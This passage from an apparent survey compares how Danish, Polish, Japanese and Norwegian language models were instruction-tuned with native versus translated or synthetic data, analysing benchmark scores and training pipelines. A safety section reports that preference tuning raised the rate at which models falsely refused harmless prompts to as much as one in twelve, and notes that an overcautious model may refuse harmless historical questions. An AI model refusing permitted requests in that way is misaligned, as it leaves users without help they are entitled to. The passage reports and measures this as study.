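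The latest version, Mimir v1.5, answered 12.3% of the questions in Daisy exactly right, the best result among the models tested. Apertus, with 8 billion weights, scored 10.8%, and Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion, scored 8.5%. Mimir's training data may have helped, because one of the training sets is called "wiki-instruct-da" and the test questions come from Wikipedia. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also changed the model's architecture and did not isolate the effect of the data, so the score can't show whether native text works better in this form than in ordinary pre-training.

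The missing experiment would start from SnakModel after its continued pre-training and before its instruction tuning. One copy would train on translated instructions and another on the same number of pairs written entirely by Danes, and native speakers would judge both copies' answers blind. The 346 existing prompts would probably be too few. If the judges accepted only one of the two answers on a quarter of the prompts, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates would be about 5 percentage points, before allowing for repeated judgements by the same people. A 3-point margin would take more than 1,000 prompts.

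## Polish: human-written instructions with and without continued pre-training

Unlike the Danish study, the Polish PLLuM project tested native instructions, though only as part of a mixture. Its team tuned four base models on a Polish instruction corpus, both with and without continued pre-training on Polish text.

### The instruction corpus

Pęzik and colleagues describe 77,574 training instructions. Human annotators wrote or adapted 38,106 of them, programs converted 33,789 from older language resources, and other language models generated 5,679. The team kept another 9,189 human-written instructions for evaluation.

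The project employed more than 50 annotators on contract. Most had degrees in linguistics or another humanities subject, and those who wrote technical tasks had degrees in computer science. New annotators trained for four weeks, and senior annotators with doctorates reviewed every instruction. The guidelines required formal, error-free Polish in the answers, though the requests could be informal. They also covered the manner of the answers, so if a user asks whether coffee is better than tea, the answer should be that it depends on taste and that both are popular in Poland.

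Some of the human-written part is not strictly native. Annotators adapted about 6,500 records from English question sets into Polish. There are also more than 3,500 dialogues, averaging about 12 turns, and for some of these the annotators chatted with an early PLLuM model and corrected its replies. Most of the material is not about Poland. In a published sample of 1,278 instructions, the topic label "computer science" appears 163 times, "culture" 55 times and "history" 48 times.

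The converted instructions come from templates filled with existing data. A film database supplies questions about when an actor was born, and a readers' website supplies ones about who wrote a book. Templates can easily produce thousands of records, but the records are repetitive, and too many of them can make a model worse at conversation. The team therefore took no more than 1,000 from most sources.

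The team kept the synthetic part small because many models' licences forbid using their output to train other models. It also wanted to avoid copying other models' biases and English habits of style, and repeated training on model output can degrade quality. The team allowed up to 5,000 synthetic records that answer questions from Polish government web pages, which would be most of the 5,679.

### A test of Polish knowledge

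The main test of the results is PLCC, the Polish Linguistic and Cultural Competency benchmark. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) describes its 600 handwritten questions, 100 each on history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. The grammar and vocabulary questions make up a third of the score and measure command of Polish rather than knowledge of Poland. Some questions are easy for most Poles, while others concern regional customs or ethnic minorities.

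About half the questions are closed, such as multiple choice or matching. The rest usually need a one-sentence answer, and most prompts ask the model to be brief. As with BLEnD, a program reduces the words of the answer to their basic forms, then checks the result against one or more rules. The "include" rule has this form:

$$\text{pass} = \bigwedge_{i}\;\bigvee_{j}\;\big(e_{ij}\text{ occurs in the answer}\big)$$

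Here $i$ indexes the required items and $j$ indexes the accepted wordings $e_{ij}$ of each item. The answer must contain at least one accepted wording of every item. For example, if a question asks which Polish women have won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the answer must include both "Szymborska" and "Tokarczuk", and an answer with only one of them scores zero. Other rules ban certain words or require items to appear in a given order.

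Older Polish benchmarks consist largely of classification tasks and adaptations of English tests. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models usually do well on those, but Dadas and colleagues found that the 72-billion-weight version scored only 39.17% on PLCC. Two of the test's four authors also worked on the PLLuM instruction corpus, although Pęzik and colleagues state that the corpus was developed independently of the test.

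### Four pipelines compared

The table gives PLCC scores for four versions of each base model. Mistral Nemo and Mixtral come from the French company Mistral, and the other two from Meta.

| Base model | Vendor's instruct model | Base plus Polish instructions | Continued pre-training plus Polish instructions | The same plus preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 23.00 | 22.33 | 56.33 | 59.50 |
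| Mixtral 8x7B | 35.33 | 32.17 | 67.17 | 68.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.67 | 24.67 | 58.00 | 60.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.83 | 38.67 | 65.17 | 66.33 |

Continued pre-training made by far the largest difference, adding 26.5 to 35 points. It helped the 70B model least, probably because that model already contained more information about Poland. The finished 8B model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which got 60.00% in Dadas and colleagues' tests.

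Much of the improvement is specific to Polish material. Pęzik and colleagues also tested the finished models on LLMzSzŁ, a collection of Polish national exams in academic and professional subjects. The finished 8B model scored 47.68% and Meta's instruct version 47.41%, so it gained only 0.3 points on the exams, compared with 38 on PLCC. By the difference-of-gains formula, almost all of the PLCC gain is specific to what that test covers. The Mixtral version gained 33 points on PLCC and 11 on the exams, so 22 points of its gain are specific to PLCC. These figures are rough because the two tests aren't matched in format or difficulty. They also measure the effect of the whole pipeline, not the instructions alone.

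### Do Polish instructions alone make a model worse?

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that tuning on their corpus is effective only after continued pre-training, and that otherwise it "even degrades the model performance". The table doesn't establish this, because the researchers don't report the base models' scores before tuning. They compare the tuned models with the vendors' instruct models instead. The Polish instructions did not improve on the vendors' own post-training for three of the four models, and did slightly better on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B.

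Three of the four differences are also small, at 4, 12 and 19 questions out of 600. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 5 points on each difference, so only the 70B model's drop of 9 points, or 55 questions, is clearly larger than chance would explain.

One possible explanation for that drop is that many of the Polish records contained facts the base model had never learned. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on such facts makes a model worse at recalling what it already knows, and the 70B model had more knowledge to lose than the 8B one. Continued pre-training would reduce the problem by teaching many of the facts first. This explanation would support the Polish team's advice, but nobody has checked which facts each base model knew.

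Another possibility is a difference in training settings. Pęzik and colleagues give a single learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for all their models. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025), a longer account of the same project, lists $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the 70B model that had continued pre-training. If the version without it used the higher rate, its weights moved further at each step, which could have caused some of the damage.

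The claim that Polish instructions are effective after continued pre-training is also untested, because the table has no model trained on translated or English instructions after continued pre-training. The scores of 56% to 67% might have been just as high with other instructions. Without a PLCC score for the model before instruction tuning, there is also no way to tell how much cultural knowledge the instructions added. An article in Science in Poland describes that model as good at Polish but ignorant of Polish culture and of which answers are polite, and it may be right about politeness. The Japanese two-by-two comparison comes closer to separating the effects of the two stages.

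Pęzik and colleagues mention further ablation experiments, in which they changed one stage at a time to study how the two stages interact. But the reference to the appendix is broken, and the paper's appendices cover only the data and annotation. The experiments in Kocoń and colleagues' longer account concern other choices.

The team also trained a 7B model from scratch on its Polish corpus. The model produced grammatical Polish but often hallucinated and did worse than other models of its size. The Polish text evidently worked best as an addition to a base model already trained on trillions of tokens in other languages. The team also trained a 12B model on the instructions for 200 passes to see whether it would suddenly improve late in training. It didn't, and the team limited later runs to two or three passes because longer training led to overfitting.

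### Where pre-training ends and instructions begin

The two stages also overlap in some of the models. Kocoń and colleagues describe a final phase of pre-training called annealing, in which a base model trains on a small, high-quality dataset while the learning rate falls steadily. Their dataset of about 500 million tokens included instruction examples in plain text, along with synthetic questions and answers based on Polish Wikipedia. They report that annealed base models produced much better instruct models, but give no figures.

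According to their list, the released 8B and 70B Llama models went through annealing, so part of the apparent gain from pre-training text may come from instructions or quiz-like questions. These can't be the main cause, because the Mistral Nemo and Mixtral versions in the table gained 34 and 35 points, and the list shows no annealing for them.

The amount of Polish text differed as well. The two Llama models trained only on the openly licensed part of the corpus, about 30 billion tokens, while the Mistral Nemo and Mixtral versions, which were for non-commercial use, trained on roughly five times as much. Yet Llama 8B gained almost the same number of points as Mistral Nemo. More text may bring diminishing returns, or annealing may have made up the difference, but this comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

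### Longer answers and higher scores

Preference tuning raised PLCC scores by 1 to 3 points, or 6 to 19 questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that longer answers may account for part of the gain. After preference tuning, the models tended to write more than necessary, and an extra sentence gives the scoring program another chance to find the required word.

If a question asks for the name of a traditional dish and the model isn't sure, it may pass by describing three dishes instead of naming one and including the right one by luck, unless the question also has an "exclude" rule. A person would probably not give that answer full marks.

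The same bias could affect the comparison with the vendors' instruct models. PLLuM's guidelines told annotators to keep dialogue answers concise, so a model tuned on the corpus might score a few points lower than one that writes longer answers. Publishing the average length of each model's answers would help settle this, as would asking Polish readers to grade a sample.

### The e-mail example

The clearest evidence for human-written instructions concerns e-mail, where the problem was a matter of norms. Polish and English have different rules for the beginning and end of a message:

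| Part of the e-mail | Polish rule or usage | English habit |
|---|---|---|
| First word after a greeting that ends in a comma | Lower case: "Szanowny Panie," and on the next line "chciałbym..." | Capital letter |
| Opening sentence | Can go straight to the request | A wish that the message finds the reader well |
| Closing phrase above the signature | No comma: "Pozdrawiam" and then the name | Comma |

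"Szanowny Panie" is a formal greeting to a man, roughly "Dear Sir", and "chciałbym" means "I would like". In Pęzik and colleagues' example of correct usage, the writer then asks about replacing an electricity meter. Their counterexample, the GPT-4-style e-mail with the translated opening, asks a professor for an appointment and also breaks both punctuation rules.

Continued pre-training didn't solve this, even though the Polish corpus contained e-mails and style guides for writing them. Many of the e-mails had non-standard spelling and punctuation, and both ways of capitalising the first line occur in ordinary Polish messages. A model trained to predict such text learns to produce both versions, and early instruction-tuned PLLuM models alternated between them.

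The team then added fewer than 100 high-quality e-mail instructions, which was enough to make the model follow the two punctuation rules and several others. Such a small number could work because the model had already seen the correct forms and only had to learn to prefer them. The two rules also appear in almost every e-mail, so each new record reinforces them.

This fits the view that instruction tuning mostly teaches form. Native instructions could teach the comma rule when billions of words of native text did not, because the instructions followed standard usage more closely than people do in their everyday writing. Polish readers who ignore the rule themselves might not notice any improvement.

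Pęzik and colleagues describe what they observed, but they don't report how often the models broke each rule before and after. They also didn't test whether 100 translated e-mails with corrected punctuation would have worked as well. Since a program could make those corrections, a team with a small budget should probably try corrected translations first. The translated opening would be harder to catch, because it has no grammar or punctuation errors and a reviewer has to recognise that Poles don't write that way.

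In a separate evaluation, Kocoń and colleagues had language models judge e-mails and formal applications. The judges gave higher scores to two PLLuM models and Bielik, another Polish model, than to Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 8B. However, one of the three judges was PLLuM's own 70B model, which may have favoured a style it learned from the same instructions.

### How preference tuning brought English habits back

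After preference tuning, the models occasionally went back to following English rules of grammar, vocabulary and style, including in e-mail punctuation that instruction tuning had corrected. Pęzik and colleagues attribute this to the preferred answers, many of which came from models trained mainly on English.

The annotation method helps explain how such answers got through. For each prompt, several open models wrote answers, and annotators usually ranked four of them. Kocoń and colleagues instructed annotators to judge correctness and helpfulness first, and to use fluency and other qualities to separate answers that were otherwise about equally good. An accurate, useful e-mail with English punctuation could therefore rank above a less useful one with perfect Polish punctuation. If all four answers had the same fault, the top-ranked answer had it too, unless the annotator rejected them all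 and wrote a new one.

The training method then reinforced whatever the winning answer contained. PLLuM used ORPO, whose loss for a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

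Here $P$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary instruction tuning on the preferred answer, and the second rewards the model for making that answer more likely than the rejected one. If the preferred answer has a comma after "Pozdrawiam", the first term makes the comma more likely, even if the annotator chose the answer for other reasons.

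Kocoń and colleagues compared four sets of preference data: English only, Polish only, Polish with repeated answers removed, and a mixture of Polish and English. As the Polish data improved, the Polish-only set consistently gave the best results. Models trained on English or mixed data were competitive on safety and general tasks, but they tended to write unnatural or incorrect Polish and sometimes missed the cultural context. The team dropped the mixed data. They had also tried machine-translated preference data, but reviewers kept only about 5% of the examples because so many had changed in meaning or had other translation errors.

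Polish prompts and Polish annotators did not remove the problem entirely. Native speakers comparing models side by side still found e-mails in correct Polish with English-style beginnings and endings. The automatic judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was less sensitive to such faults. It compared answers with reference texts, and human reviewers found that it tended to overrate linguistic correctness. It scored Meta's 8B instruct model slightly higher for correct Polish than PLLuM's 8B model (0.950 against 0.928).

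### Safety and false refusals

Preference tuning was also the main safety stage. Pęzik and colleagues tested the models on 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones. The table shows how often each model answered harmful prompts unsafely and how often it refused harmless ones, before and after preference tuning.

| Model, with continued pre-training | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | False refusals before | False refusals after |
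|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 77.61% | 1.03% | 0.62% | 3.31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.63% | 0.78% | 0.56% | 8.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.60% | 0.76% | 1.20% | 5.27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.69% | 0.79% | 0.36% | 5.22% |

The 12B model's false refusals rose from about 60 prompts to about 320. The Mixtral version did worst, refusing roughly one harmless prompt in twelve. The harmless prompts covered the same 14 hazard categories as the harmful ones, so the models probably refuse everyday requests less often.

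Without the safety stage, all four models would have been unfit for public use. The team also could not have relied on a vendor's safety training in English. On a newly generated set of prompts, Meta's 8B instruct model gave unsafe answers to 0.32% of the English prompts and 24.27% of the Polish ones.

The preference data included socially and politically sensitive questions from Polish public debate, on subjects such as history and international relations. A model that has become too cautious might refuse a harmless question about Polish history, and a user would see that as a lack of cultural knowledge. The published results don't break refusals down by topic, so they can't show whether this happened.

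### Polish models and frontier models

Frontier models overtook the Polish ones on PLCC long ago. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.17% in Pęzik and colleagues' paper, 21 points above the best PLLuM model. The table also includes earlier scores from Dadas and colleagues and later ones from developers and benchmark-tracking websites.

| Model | PLCC score |
|---|---|
| Bielik 2.3, 11B | 62.17 |
| PLLuM, based on Mixtral 8x7B | 68.17 |
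| Bielik 3, 11B | 71.83 |
| GPT-4o | 81.33 |
| o1 | 89.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 95.83 |

The score for the newest Bielik model in the table comes from *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), and the Gemini score comes from Wizwand, a benchmark tracker. Codesota's *Polish, measured honestly* (2026) reported a best result of 97 in May 2026. A model with that score gets about 18 of the 600 questions wrong, so the test no longer separates the strongest models well.

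The Polish models look better against models of similar size. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) reports that a Bielik model with 4.5 billion weights scored 42.33%, while Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion scored 26.67%. A small open model can also run on an organisation's own computers, which matters to a public office that can't send its data abroad.

Bielik went through a similar pipeline to PLLuM. Dadas and colleagues describe version 2.3 as an enlarged Mistral 7B that trained further on Polish text and then on Polish instructions. It scored 40 points higher than Mistral 7B overall, but the gain varied by category:

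| Category | Mistral 7B | Bielik 2.3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture and tradition | 9 | 61 | 52 |
| History | 30 | 76 | 46 |
| Vocabulary | 16 | 61 | 45 |
| Geography | 27 | 68 | 41 |
| Art and entertainment | 22 | 58 | 36 |
| Grammar | 27 | 49 | 22 |

The largest gain was in culture and tradition, which fits the Danish finding that a model improved most on customs after more training on local text. The smallest was in grammar, where many questions require explicit knowledge of linguistic terms and rules. The comparison covers the whole pipeline and an increase in model size, so it can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

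PLLuM's developers have since expanded their human-written data. The model card for the versions they released in December 2025 lists about 70,000 manually curated Polish instructions, nearly twice as many as before.

PLCC consists of direct factual questions, so a high score doesn't show that a model will use those facts without being asked. Kocoń and colleagues tested this with essays from the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam, in which students are expected to refer to Polish literature. Four models wrote ten essays each, and experts counted the cultural references and the errors.

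| Model | Polish references | Foreign references | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM 8x7B | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 12 | 53 |
| Bielik 2.3 | 3 | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 made the fewest errors and scored 59.50% on PLCC, but it didn't mention a single Polish work. Bielik scored slightly higher on PLCC but referred to foreign culture far more often than to Polish culture. Knowledge of Polish culture was evidently not enough to make a model draw on it.

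PLLuM's instructions may explain the difference, since the guidelines encouraged annotators to set their examples in Polish culture, history and everyday life. But the models also differed in their pre-training text and preference data, and ten essays on one exam task are a small sample. A better test would compare two copies of one continued pre-trained model on the same task, one tuned on PLLuM's human-written instructions and the other on translated ones.

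## Japanese: separating cultural knowledge from following instructions

The Polish project tuned no model on foreign instructions after continued pre-training, so it couldn't show what Polish instructions added. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a Japanese experiment that did include such a model. The researchers tuned two models, one with continued pre-training on Japanese text and one without, separately in English and in Japanese, and tested every version in Japanese.

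The Japanese instructions, though, were translated rather than written by Japanese speakers. They came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations from a public website. The researchers removed toxic conversations, kept the user's first message from each of the others and dropped duplicates. This left 453,889 requests, mostly in English, which DeepL translated into Japanese. Two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemma 2 27B, then each wrote a full set of Japanese answers.

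The data therefore combines human-written requests from abroad with synthetic answers. A question about American tax forms, for example, would be translated into Japanese and given a fluent Japanese answer. The experiment can show the effect of tuning in Japanese, but not what Japanese authors would have contributed.

In English, human requests did help. Ma and colleagues compared theirs with requests written by a language model, taken from the Magpie dataset, and kept the number of records and the answering model the same. With answers from Llama 405B, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 out of 10 using human requests and 5.61 using Magpie's. With answers from Gemma, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. They ran no equally controlled comparison in Japanese.

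### Scores in Japanese

The main test was Japanese MT-Bench, which adapts an English test to Japan's language, education and society. It has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, and a version of GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.64 after tuning on the translated requests and Gemma's answers to them, while Meta's own instruct version scored 4.65. Of the five base models, only Gemma 2 9B did slightly worse with the new data than with its vendor's post-training.

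The same Llama model scored just 3.85 after tuning on Ja-Self-Instruct, which contains 52,002 records that GPT-4 wrote. To make the dataset, Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024) translated 175 English example tasks, had two native speakers correct the Japanese, and asked GPT-4 to write more, as they describe in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*. In their own tests, every base model scored higher after tuning on this data than on a machine translation of Alpaca. Llama 2 7B, for instance, scored 5.71 with Ja-Self-Instruct and 4.45 with the translation.

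Dataset size explains only part of Ja-Self-Instruct's low score. When Ma and colleagues cut their set to 52,002 records, Llama 3.1 8B trained on it still scored 5.15. Answer length may matter more. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write 17 new records at a time under a length limit, so its answers were probably short, and LLM judges tend to reward detail. Since both the requests and the answers differ between the two sets, the gap doesn't show that human-written requests work better in Japanese.

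### Choosing a teacher

The teacher is the model that writes the answers, and the student is the model trained on them. Llama 405B was the better teacher in English. It scored 8.33 on the English test, against 7.89 for Gemma 27B, and its students beat Gemma's on all four base models in that experiment. In Japanese, Gemma's students did much better, although Gemma has about one-fifteenth as many weights.

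Gemma led Llama 405B by only 0.32 points on the Japanese test, but the gap between their students was larger, which Ma and colleagues find counterintuitive. It is less surprising that the teacher with the higher Japanese score produced the better Japanese students. The same widening occurred with one of the English base models, OLMo 2 13B, where a 0.44-point gap between the teachers became a gap of more than a point between the students. A team choosing a teacher should test candidates in the target language, and preferably compare small trial students too.

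### Crossing the two stages

To compare training stages, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B, which is the same model after continued pre-training on Japanese text. They tuned each model on the English and Japanese versions of the data with Gemma's answers. They treated MT-Bench as a test of how well a model uses Japanese, and academic tasks, including question answering, summarisation and translation, as a test of how well it understands Japanese. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

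| Instruction tuning | MT-Bench, Llama | MT-Bench, Swallow | Academic tasks, Llama | Academic tasks, Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| English | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Japanese | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Most of the gain in conversation came from learning to answer requests at all. English tuning raised Llama's Japanese MT-Bench score from 0.12 to 0.50, and Japanese tuning added another 0.06. Some of that 0.06 may come from replying in Japanese more often. On the academic tasks, tuning in either language changed the scores by at most 0.01, while continued pre-training added 0.04 to 0.06.

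Swallow tuned in English and Llama tuned in Japanese both scored 0.56 on MT-Bench, but Swallow scored 0.04 higher on the academic tasks. A developer who looked only at MT-Bench, which tests conversation, would have considered the two models equally good at Japanese.

The table also shows whether Japanese tuning works better after continued pre-training. If it did, the gain from tuning in Japanese instead of English would be larger for Swallow than for Llama:

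$$I = (S_{\text{Swallow, JA}} - S_{\text{Swallow, EN}}) - (S_{\text{Llama, JA}} - S_{\text{Llama, EN}})$$

On MT-Bench this is $(0.62 - 0.56) - (0.56 - 0.50) = 0$. Rounding could hide a difference of up to 0.02, but the two stages seem to have contributed separately. This result doesn't support the Polish team's view that instructions in the local language help only after continued pre-training, although the Polish instructions had much more local content.

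"Using" and "understanding" are better read as names for groups of tests than as two distinct abilities. Question answering can depend on factual knowledge as well as reading, and an average over such varied tasks could hide a large gain on questions about Japan. The MT-Bench categories give a more direct but much rougher measure of culture.

### Humanities and manners

Continued pre-training clearly improved performance in the humanities category, which includes Japanese history, finance and social manners. Instruction tuning alone was enough for writing, role-play, extracting information from a text, and science. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that role-play needs few facts, and that the base model has already learned its science from text in other languages but was trained on much less text about Japanese manners. Continued pre-training also produced large gains on the Polish culture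 test, which fits this pattern.

The evidence is thin, however. Each category has only ten questions, and the paper shows the category scores only in a chart. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the margin of error on the average difference is $1.96 \times 2/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, which reduces random variation from the answers but not from the choice of questions. Swallow had the best humanities score of all five students in a second comparison, but that comparison used the same ten questions.

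The category also mixes facts with norms, so a model could gain on history while its advice on manners stayed the same.

Ma and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning in a new language doesn't improve culture-specific knowledge. This is plausible for translated requests with synthetic answers, since the requests seldom call for knowledge about Japan. But the conclusion is too broad for instruction tuning in general, because they didn't train any model on answers written by Japanese authors.

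### Instructions by Japanese authors

Most early Japanese instruction data was translated or converted from older resources. The 2.5 million records in Suzuki, Hirano and Sakaji's *From Base to Conversational* (2023), for example, were converted. In July 2023 the research institute RIKEN began building a dataset called ichikara-instruction ("ichikara" means "from scratch"), which Sekine, Ando and colleagues describe in *ichikara-instruction LLMのための日本語インストラクションデータの作成* (2024).

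Annotators invented questions or drew on existing ones, and a different annotator usually wrote the answer. Two more people checked it. By December 2023 the project had 4,802 question-answer pairs and a target of 10,000. Companies shared the cost of about 20 million yen in return for early access.

Sekine and colleagues give examples of what they wanted to avoid. In a Japanese translation of Dolly, a question about the difference between Holland and the Netherlands became one about the difference between "Oranda" and "Oranda". A question about things to do on a snowy day became the name of an ice cream, Yukimi Daifuku. Another record sorts the days of the week by their first letter, which makes little sense in Japanese, and a list of five popular musicians starts with Taylor Swift and ends with Lady Gaga.

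Native authors make mistakes too. In one of the three sample records, the answer to a question about the latest end to Japan's rainy season gives 17 June to 4 August as 101 days and 11 June to 1 August as 174 days, when both periods are about seven weeks. The checkers looked for natural Japanese, adherence to the guidelines and signs of copying, but the published procedure doesn't mention checking facts.

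Kojima and Kitagishi (2024), in *大規模言語モデル houou (鳳凰)*, compared this data with translated instructions at the software company Money Forward. They started from a version of Llama 2 7B that already had continued pre-training on Japanese text and tuned it on the 4,802 pairs. GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of models tuned on translated data. The 40 questions came from the Rakuda benchmark and all concern Japan's history, society, government or geography:

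| Opponent's tuning data | Native version won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, machine-translated | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| OpenAssistant, machine-translated | 70% | 15% | 15% |

These margins are too large to be chance, and the native set was much smaller than either translated one. But the native version may have won because its answers were more detailed, not because it knew more about Japanese culture. An annotator sorted the judge's reasons for preferring it to GPT-3.5, and about 80% of the wins were for detail. Its answers averaged 513 tokens, compared with 371 for GPT-3.5. Only two wins were for accuracy, both on requests to list places, such as five major cities in Hokkaido. Sekine and colleagues describe Dolly's own answers as simple, so the judge's preference for detail probably also helped the native version against the translated data.

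The native version also did worse on reading comprehension, scoring 65.3 compared with 76.4 and 72.3 for the models tuned on translations. That test compares short answers with a reference, so the native version probably scored lower because it tends to write long answers, as was suggested for the Thai models.

Adding native data raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 from 27.5% with 1,003 pairs to 37.5% with 2,903 and 67.5% with 4,802. But Sekine and colleagues report that the version with 2,903 pairs had already beaten the translated sets on 82.5% and 77.5% of questions, and adding more pairs didn't widen that lead. The test had only 40 questions, so a change of a few points means little.

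They also report a test by the company Stockmark, which tuned separate versions of its own Japanese model on translated Dolly, OpenAssistant and Alpaca and on 1,003 native pairs. Human evaluators judged that the version tuned on native data answered the most business questions correctly, although the other sets were about 15 to 90 times larger. This is good evidence that native data improved answer quality, but neither test isolates a cultural effect. Stockmark's questions were about business. Money Forward's were about Japan, but its results for ELYZA-tasks-100, a general test of open answers, omit the two models tuned on translated data, so the native set's lead could be just as large on general questions.

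A team can't easily expand such a dataset with a language model. In *日本語インストラクションデータの多様化に向けた合成手法の検討*, Miyazato, Nakayama and Sekine (2026) tried to add variety because attempts to expand ichikara-instruction kept producing similar requests.

### Native requests with synthetic answers in LLM-jp-4

The most recent large Japanese project uses ichikara-instruction but discards its answers. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, that the Japanese research group LLM-jp trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. These models reason before they answer, so their tuning data must include written reasoning. The team had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, write the reasoning and a new answer for nearly every request.

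| Data | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues' Japanese sets | Chatbot users, mostly in English | Llama 405B or Gemma 27B |
| Ja-Self-Instruct | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| ichikara-instruction | Japanese annotators | Japanese annotators |
| ichikara-instruction in LLM-jp-4 | Japanese annotators | gpt-oss-120b |

The main exceptions are a safety set of 1,462 prompts and 249 questions about the models themselves, for which the team kept the human answers. The ichikara requests supply only about 1% of the tuning tokens. Preference tuning didn't restore native speakers' influence, because the team also used gpt-oss-120b to choose the better answers. (The Japanese part of CARE, a set of answers to cultural questions, rated by native speakers, is meant for preference tuning.) Most of LLM-jp-4's knowledge of Japan therefore probably comes from earlier training,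 where the sampling weights raised the Japanese share of the first corpus from 3.5% to roughly 16%.

The larger model averaged 0.605 on a broad set of Japanese tasks, about the same as Qwen3 8B (0.608) and gpt-oss-20b (0.604). In English it scored 0.650, below Qwen3 8B (0.714) and gpt-oss-20b (0.704). It scored 0.820 on a Japanese version of MMLU, compared with 0.590 for the group's previous flagship. Liu and colleagues did not report a separate score for Japanese culture or tune a version without the ichikara requests.

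Their conversation tests include 400 questions that people wrote in Japanese, as well as MT-Bench in both languages. GPT-5.4 judged all the answers.

| Model | MT-Bench, English (of 10) | MT-Bench, Japanese (of 10) | Handwritten Japanese questions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-4 32B | 7.86 | 7.82 | 3.61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.85 | 7.33 | 3.16 |
| GPT-4o | 7.69 | 7.29 | 4.07 |

LLM-jp-4 and gpt-oss-20b score equally in English, but LLM-jp-4 leads by about half a point in Japanese, so its advantage is specific to Japanese. GPT-4o scores below both models on the Japanese MT-Bench, which Liu and colleagues describe as a translation, but above both on the handwritten questions. Perhaps the handwritten questions require more knowledge, which a larger model is more likely to have, but the paper doesn't sort them by subject.

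## Norwegian: five thousand instructions about national culture

Unlike most of the instruction sets described so far, the Norwegian set described in *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (Gulla, Liu and Zhang, 2026) is mostly about the country itself. Of its 4,944 instructions, 3,611 concern Norwegian culture and 974 concern Norwegian words and expressions. NorwAI, a research centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), used the set to tune two models. These models are a good test of whether a few thousand native instructions can teach a model about a culture.

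### Writing and checking the set

The writers were 53 NTNU students from different fields. NorwAI required them to know Norwegian expressions and local culture, and screened them with a questionnaire. They handed in items each week for three weeks. Two more students checked the items and sent back those that weren't good enough.

That is about 93 items per writer, but each checker had to review more than 800 a week. Even a full-time checker would have had about three minutes per item, enough to notice awkward wording but often too little to verify a fact.

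Nearly all the items (4,623) are questions with written answers, while 220 are multiple choice and 101 are summarization tasks. In one culture item, someone has heard that colleagues took part in "10 på topp" and asks what it is. According to the answer, it is a hiking scheme run by the company sports association for Oslo and Akershus, in which people register the summits they have reached and enter a prize draw. The published question contains a stray "i" ("in"), as if a place name had dropped out.

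An American author would be unlikely to ask about "10 på topp", but some items are less distinctively Norwegian. One question is which of five feelings don't go with having "sommerfugler i magen" (correct answers: sorrow and anger). English has the same idiom, butterflies in the stomach, so an item translated from English could have been almost identical.

The set's breadth may limit what a model can learn from it. The punctuation rules in the small Polish e-mail set recurred in almost every record, but a fact like the meaning of "10 på topp" may appear only once. Even at 200 tokens per item, the set would contain only about a million tokens, compared with about 51 billion in the earlier training corpus for NorwAI's 7B model. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the set should affect how a model answers questions about Norway more than the facts it can draw on.

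### Evidence for NorwAI's claim

Gulla and colleagues write that tuning on the set enables models to "reflect Norwegian cultural nuances". Their evaluation doesn't compare models with and without the set, so it doesn't directly support this claim. Their table of Norwegian knowledge tests includes NorwAI's base models but not the instruction-tuned ones.

They report one test of an instruction-tuned model. The media company Schibsted had evaluators rate three summaries of each of 51 news articles without knowing who or what had written them. A journalist wrote one, GPT-4 another and NorwAI's tuned Mixtral model the third. NorwAI's model got the highest average rating.

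This is encouraging evidence that the model summarises Norwegian news well, but weak evidence about the effect of the cultural instructions. The article being summarised supplies the facts, and only about 2% of the training items are summaries. NorwAI's pre-training corpus also included Schibsted's news articles, so the base model may already have learned the style.

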